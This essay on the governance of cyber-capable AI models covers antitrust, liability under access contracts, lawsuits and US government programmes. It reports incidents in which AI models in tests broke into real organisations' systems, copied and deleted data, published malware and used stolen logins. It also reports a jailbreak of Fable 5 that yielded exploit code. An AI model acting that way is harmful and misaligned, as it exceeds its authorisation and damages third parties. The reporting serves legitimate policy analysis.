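The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but most welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber also signed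 the November letter asking Congress to renew the 2015 act, but that act concerns exchanging warnings, which is very different from jointly delaying products.

Fear of antitrust is therefore a poor excuse for not warning a rival about a jailbreak or a stolen login, but it is a good reason not to agree on release dates. The law probably should make such agreements difficult, because customers can't easily tell a delay for safety from one that lets four companies avoid competing. If a slowdown is necessary, a public rule would be safer than a private agreement, and it would bind every developer, including those that didn't want to join.

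Many activities fall between these two, such as joint testing or a shared list of banned customers. Singh recommends asking for a business review letter, which could limit what members exchange and how long access stays exclusive. The Justice Department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter makes government action less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. Still, a developer with a letter would understand its legal risk much better, and outsiders could learn from the published request what the rivals planned to do together.

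## Who is liable when something goes wrong?

Suppose someone uses a restricted AI model to break into a retailer's computers, and the attack costs the retailer $3 million. The attacker probably can't pay that much, so the retailer will look for a company that can, such as the AI developer or the member whose access the attacker used. A contract divides such costs between developer and member, but the retailer didn't sign it, so it has to rely on the general law. In the United States, where both developers are based, courts have decided very little about hacking by AI models.

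### What members agree to

OpenAI's participant addendum, written when its programme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber, puts most of the risk on the member. Only the member's own staff may use the model, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". The member is responsible for all activity under its logins and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary.

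If someone uses the logins in breach of these terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party, the member must indemnify OpenAI, meaning reimburse it for the payment and its legal costs. Business software contracts often cap what a customer can owe, for example at one year's fees. The addendum removes any such cap, so a firm that pays OpenAI $50,000 a year could owe it millions.

Anthropic's public rules require a company officer to sign off on each service a member offers to customers and, unlike OpenAI's addendum, cover data retention. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lets the company suspend users on suspicion of a violation. Applicants accept the programme's full terms in Anthropic's portal. The public rules don't include an indemnity or a limit on damages, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic and a member would divide the retailer's $3 million.

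### A member misuses the model

If a penetration tester at a member firm breaks into a retailer's computers to steal card numbers, he commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Prosecutors have to prove that he intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information. The retailer can also sue him under the act for its losses.

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that employees commit as part of their job, but stealing for oneself probably doesn't count. The retailer would therefore have to prove that the firm was negligent, meaning that it owed the retailer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused the loss by that failure. Even then the retailer might lose, because many US courts don't award damages for negligence that causes a stranger purely financial harm.

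A negligence claim against the developer would depend largely on what the developer knew about the tester. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit over a ChatGPT user, brought by a woman who says OpenAI acknowledged that her report of abuse was "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. The retailer would have a much better case if somebody had sent OpenAI a similar warning about the tester than if the tester had passed every check.

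Her suit also claims that the product had a defective design. Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. A model that writes exploits for penetration testers is working as designed, so the retailer would probably have to show that the developer could have blocked this attack without making the model useless to honest testers. The developer could also reply that the tester would otherwise have downloaded GLM-5.3.

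If a court nevertheless orders OpenAI to pay $1 million, the indemnity lets OpenAI claim that sum from the tester's firm. If the firm has only $200,000, OpenAI bears the other $800,000. The contract doesn't reduce what the retailer can claim from OpenAI or the firm.

### Access leaks and someone attacks a third party

OpenAI's indemnity covers "any use" of a member's logins that breaks the rules, which seems to include use by a thief. The member might have to reimburse OpenAI even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The retailer, by contrast, has to prove that the member was careless, which would be easier if the member had assured the developer that it used phishing-resistant logins when it didn't.

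The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April got access through a contractor, so a member's promises would not have helped. Any victim could have sued both Anthropic and the contractor, and each could then have tried to recover its costs from the other. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then suing the manufacturer.

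The retailer would also have to connect the attack to the model, and the best evidence would be in the developer's logs. A court can order the developer to hand them over, but Anthropic usually keeps logs for 30 days, so they may be gone if the retailer discovers the break-in two months later. If the thief had stolen the model's weights, the developer would never have had logs of the attack.

### An authorised test reaches the wrong computers

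A bank can authorise an attack on its own systems but not on its payroll supplier's. A tester who enters the supplier's systems by mistake probably hasn't committed a crime, because he thought he had permission. The supplier could still sue him for failing to check which systems the test covered. He would also have broken OpenAI's rule against targeting live systems without authorisation, so his firm might owe OpenAI money.

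AI developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by the security firm Irregular had left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

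| Model | Consequences for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a company's user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real |

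Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's July post describes working with them to repair the damage but doesn't mention compensation.

The organisations would have a fairly strong argument that Anthropic was careless, because its own post lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking for internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live. They could also sue Irregular. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that isn't an admission of legal liability. Meta, whose model also hacked a company during a test, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

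A prosecution would be harder. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), argues that a company could be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. It cites a provision of the federal hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Under that provision, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, and Anthropic didn't know that its tests were connected. The paper also cites as precedent the 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers, but Morris had released it onto the network on purpose.

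No court has yet decided whose intention counts when a model breaks in by itself. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same law against Perplexity, another AI company, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question. In September Anthropic described its models' behaviour as reckless. A claimant would be sure to quote this, although it doesn't prove that the company itself was reckless.

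Mistaken belief would be a weaker defence in a separate test by AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the most serious known incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he instead asked OpenAI to publish the models' logs and provide $100 million worth of computing power.

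A legal nonprofit called LASST sued OpenAI in September, claiming that it had broken California's hacking law. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a new state law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the harm or that others share the blame. LASST must also show that the breach injured LASST itself, and its main evidence is that employees spent dozens of hours briefing people about it. That seems a thin basis for the case.

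California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and he doesn't need to show an injury to his own office. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states had complained in August that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

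California is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The penalty for this attack would be $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents counts as one violation, or $42.5 million if each of the roughly 17,000 actions does. OpenAI could afford either, so a court order restricting its tests might matter more. Neither lawsuit seeks damages for Hugging Face.

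### A member delays a fix

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's scan system uses a restricted model to find 50 flaws. It postpones repairing 20 of them, and attackers use one of the 20 to steal patients' records from the company. The patients could sue it for negligence or for breaking an implied promise to protect their data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a user made both claims against OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel after a data breach, although that case wasn't about a delayed repair.

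The patients would have to prove that the attackers used this particular flaw, that the company could reasonably have fixed or shielded it in time, and that the theft harmed them. The company could answer that it had repaired the most serious flaws first, or that an untested patch might have shut down hospitals. These are good defences if the flaw looked minor and was three weeks old, but poor ones if the company had known for six months that it was critical.

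Regulators and shareholders might sue as well. In 2019 the credit agency Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. It had received a warning about the flaw and told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but didn't check that they had.

The AI developer would probably not be liable for the delay in repairing the flaw, since it supplied the means to find it. Neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's public rules set a deadline for repairs.

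### Is it safer not to know?

The Equifax case shows that a warning can become evidence. Without the warning, Equifax could have argued that it had no reason to suspect the flaw. LASST makes a similar argument about OpenAI, which took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed its tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control.

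Openness can also help claimants. Much of LASST's complaint comes from OpenAI's own technical report and one by METR, an independent evaluator. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should investigate and publish less.

Negligence also covers what a company should have known, so ignorance isn't a reliable defence. California criticises OpenAI for learning of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and a claimant could argue that it should have looked sooner. As models that find flaws become cheaper, failing to use one will look less reasonable.

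Whether a member reduces its liability by searching for flaws depends on how many of them it can fix. In this invented example, a member pays $2 million in damages if a court finds it liable for a breach.

| | Chance of a breach | Chance of liability after a breach | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't search | 10% | 30% | $60,000 |
| Searches and fixes most flaws | 4% | 60% | $48,000 |
| Searches and fixes few flaws | 8% | 60% | $96,000 |

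The member in the last row is safer from attackers than if it hadn't searched, but it can expect to pay more in court. A small organisation with nobody to fix what it finds therefore has a legal reason not to search. The 2015 information-sharing act doesn't remove this problem, because it protects companies from lawsuits over sharing a warning but not over ignoring one.

Keeping good records helps. Cohen and colleagues advise that before developers reduce a model's safeguards, they document the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. ZURB's *Your Agent Hacked a Company. Now Who Pays?* warns that such a log will be either the company's defence or "the plaintiff's best exhibit". A member that postpones a repair should also record why. It needn't fear fixing the flaw after a breach, because US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

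### Would different rules work better?

A safe harbour would protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute such research under the federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't bind states or private claimants. A statute could protect researchers from both. But good-faith research can still damage a victim's computers, and a broad safe harbour might have left Hugging Face with no claim. A better rule would protect researchers from prosecution, and from lawsuits over harmless tests, but still make them pay for damage they cause through carelessness.

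Mandatory insurance would help the retailer when the responsible firm has only $200,000. Insurers might also insist on better security, as they do for nuclear plants. But they would struggle to set a price. If each of 200 members has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss, the average cost is $100,000 per member a year, which a bank could pay but a volunteer maintainer couldn't. If all 200 rely on the same contractor, the insurer may also face a 1% risk of losing $2 billion at once. Past claims offer little guidance when the technology changes so quickly. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions an open-source agent that attracted 80,000 endorsements from developers within days. Requiring insurance only for the most permissive tiers, with a limit on the payout, seems more practical than requiring it from everyone.

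Strict liability would make developers pay for harm their models cause even if they took reasonable care. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. ZURB reports that California, New York and Rhode Island are moving towards making an AI's maker liable whenever a human would be liable for the same act. That isn't quite strict liability, because a human who took reasonable care often isn't liable.

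In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect but don't have to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim, so the rules would help an injured patient but not a hacked retailer.

The best argument against strict liability is that it would discourage developers from giving strong models to defenders. If OpenAI had to pay for any crime a member committed, it would probably admit only large companies that could reimburse it, while attackers could still download GLM-5.3. This objection is much weaker for a developer's own tests, because the developer alone decides when to remove the safeguards and can avoid most of the cost by properly isolating the test. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

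## What part does government play?

Lawsuits come after the damage, but the US government also tries to prevent damage by bringing companies together, collecting reports of flaws and influencing who may use the strongest models. However, its intelligence agencies use vulnerabilities to break into foreign computers, which makes companies wary of reporting new vulnerabilities to the government.

### Somewhere to talk

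From 2006, officials and infrastructure companies could meet through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law normally requires the government's outside advisers to meet in public, but CIPAC was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness in its network without revealing it to attackers. The Department of Homeland Security closed the council in March 2025, 13 months before Glasswing began.

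CISA was still developing the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in February 2026. Nick Andersen, who later became the agency's acting director, said then that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted the new framework to include working groups on topics such as undersea cables and to give a voice to companies that had no clear place in CIPAC.

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an AI-ISAC, which would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 agencies were circulating a draft memo on it, and Andersen had no launch date. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group". To some extent the industry already had, because the Frontier Model Forum's members had been exchanging warnings under their agreement for almost a year. An AI-ISAC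 could still be useful if it included the hospitals, banks and utilities that the Forum leaves out.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War, the current name for the Defense Department. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, runs the platform that receives the reports.

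Suppose a bank scans the file-unpacking library with a restricted model and reports the missing length check. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. According to ExecutiveGov, a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case on the platform. CERT/CC can then contact the two volunteers. Gold Eagle is also supposed to advise software makers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies on what to fix first. A White House official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said government and industry engineers would work on the fixes together, and the government would use models such as Mythos to look for more flaws.

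Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order anyone to repair anything. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving and prioritising reports, but it gave no figures and didn't name the companies involved, although Anthropic had promised to join.

Critics most often say that the government is duplicating private work. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had recently started projects to coordinate or repair flaws in open-source software. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). He would rather see CISA regain the staff and partnerships it has lost.

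Moussouris is more hopeful about the idea but doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Faster software wouldn't solve that problem if people still have to contact each maintainer. She also points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse can stop only its own participants from scanning the same code twice. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency may need to install the same patches in different orders.

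The government knows things that private coordinators don't, such as which industries a foreign hacking group is preparing to attack. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, which runs one of the competing projects, thinks government has an important job in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Gold Eagle would therefore probably do the most good by concentrating on a few severe flaws and helping operators who can't simply install a patch.

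Putting the Treasury in charge makes some sense, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years, not with the Treasury. In late November an intruder got into systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) also mentions recent breaches at the CIA and FBI. Gold Eagle's database of unpatched flaws from many companies would attract the same sort of intruder, though these breaches don't show that it is insecure.

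Companies also want to know whether reporting a flaw will expose them to legal risk. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing act, which is due to expire on 11 December, and a White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the act lapses. Participants could agree to confidentiality in such a contract, but it wouldn't prevent lawsuits by third parties.

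Moussouris wants the government to measure how quickly people now repair flaws, so that it can later tell whether Gold Eagle helped. Without that comparison, a large number of reports would be as uninformative as the totals from CISA's old threat feed.

### A voluntary framework

President Trump ordered the creation of the clearinghouse on 2 June. The same order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government a part in releasing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials.

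A 30-day wait would matter a great deal to defenders. It would have cut Glasswing's head start from 143 days to 113, and in the hypothetical timetable even the first fixes take 120 days to reach most users. A developer can avoid the delay by giving the government access to the model during the developer's own testing.

The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block compulsory permits unless a law supported them. But the Commerce Department already had legal power over exports, and it used that power against Anthropic ten days after the order.

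Later in June, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the initial release of its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI agreed but didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A developer that has seen the government take a competitor's model off the market may not feel free to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

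Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The tests may need to stay secret, since they could show attackers what to try, but the rules for choosing partners don't need to be secret, and a security firm can't prepare an application without them.

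The government's part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, is easier to defend. It affects few organisations, and an intelligence agency may know that an apparently respectable applicant works for a foreign government.

### What the suspension did to defenders

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing members, the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including an American hospital supplier.

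| Date in June and July | Access |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide and announces that access to Mythos 5 is back too |

The approved US organisations were without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and others for up to 19 days. That was 10% to 13% of the head start that Glasswing had begun in April. But the organisations had used Mythos 5 for only three days, and some still had Mythos Preview. Members could also keep repairing flaws they had already found. Maintainers were already struggling to keep up, so a short pause in finding new flaws probably delayed few repairs. The effect on ENISA was worse because it lost its access.

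Anthropic's account does not count the interrupted scans or postponed patches, so the total harm is uncertain. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a stricter filter for Fable 5. The filter blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests, which is a lasting drawback for defenders who use the model.

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker public models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new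 safeguards extremely strong.

On the published facts, suspending Mythos 5 was a strange response to the jailbreak. Its users didn't need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had already vetted them and permitted them to do the work that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. The government could have restricted only Fable 5, the public model, and let the vetted defenders keep working. However, Anthropic wants the jailbreak to look harmless, and officials may have had other information.

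### Governments also keep flaws

A flaw in an email program might let the NSA read a foreign ministry's messages, but only until the ministry installs a patch. If American hospitals use the same program, keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed too. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. The White House published its rules in November 2017.

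An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five working days to declare an interest. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as the Treasury, the Commerce Department and Homeland Security.

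The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for spying or police work. It also weighs the effect on relations with companies and allies. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it has to review the decision every year. Confidentiality agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can exempt a flaw from the usual procedure.

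The best-known failure is EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. After somebody stole it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April. In May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Slow installation of the patch was partly to blame, but hospitals would have had far more time to install it if the NSA had warned Microsoft years earlier.

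The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. It didn't reveal how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses.

AI models could also overwhelm the procedure. If agencies used the models to find 10,000 flaws a month and disagreed about one in ten, a board that spent ten minutes on each dispute would need about 167 hours a month. The board could rush its decisions or leave flaws undisclosed while they await review.

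The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA about Gold Eagle's clearinghouse and doesn't prohibit spies from using the reports. This raises the same fear as China's compulsory vulnerability-reporting rule, that spies will exploit flaws before they are patched. A flaw is of little use to a spy if it will be patched in two weeks, but it could be valuable if it waits in a queue for six months. A company that suspects its report will end up with the NSA may prefer to contact the maintainers directly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes industry trust as the condition for Gold Eagle's success. A public promise to use the reports only for defence would help, especially if an inspector general checked that agencies kept it.

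Early access to models raises a similar problem. An intelligence agency with a 30-day lead could use it to stockpile zero-days. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model, but they would presumably be in the unpublished framework.

### Defenders outside the United States

At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when Glasswing's international members could regain access to Mythos 5. The order of 12 June applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Conner also found it unclear whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

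Foreign applicants warrant close examination because another government might force a company to hand over its access, and American investigators may struggle to get records after a leak abroad. But American hospitals also use software maintained in other countries. If the two volunteers who maintain a program live in Poland and Brazil, refusing them access leaves the flaw in the hospitals' software.

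A French power company that builds its defences around Mythos also risks losing the model if Washington withdraws it. GLM-5.3 may be weaker, but nobody can switch off a copy on the company's own computers. Restrictions on allies could therefore send customers to Chinese developers without keeping anything from attackers. It would make more sense to judge firms in allied countries by their security, and to exclude only those from countries whose laws could force a member to break its promises.

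### Who should run the programmes?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually run this kind of work. Six months later, Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program, which it runs itself.

A developer knows what its model can do, sees unusual requests first and can close an account within minutes. But it can also reject a competitor, change the rules to suit its business or lose interest in small customers that cost more to vet than they pay.

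An independent body could save developers and the firms they vet work. Suppose five developers each check the same 1,000 firms at $500 per firm. Together they spend $2.5 million, while a joint body would spend $500,000 and each firm would fill in one form. The body could also hear appeals from people who have no contract with it to lose, and send fake applicants to test the vetting. But if it wrongly approved a criminal, he would get access to all five developers' models instead of one. It would also depend on the developers for money and logs. If their executives controlled it, rejected applicants could reasonably suspect that the developers were protecting their own products.

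A government agency could demand the logs, use secret intelligence to check applicants and pay for models for hospitals that can't afford them. These powers would help, but the US government's record in 2025 and 2026 is discouraging. It closed CIPAC before its replacement was ready, cut off MS-ISAC's funding, suspended vetted defenders along with everyone else and kept the rules for new models secret. Foreign members would also have to trust an agency of a government that may be spying on them.

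An independent body therefore seems the best choice for setting admission rules and hearing appeals, provided that maintainers and small defenders have seats on its board. Developers should still be able to close a suspicious account immediately and settle any dispute afterwards. The government could inspect the body, warn it about particular applicants and subsidise poorer members. The government also needs some power to stop a dangerous release, but it should publish the conditions for using that power and normally let vetted defenders keep working.

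The main difficulty is time, because the developers would have to set up the new body before the next model that needs it arrives. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year just to agree to exchange information, more than twice as long as Glasswing's head start lasted.
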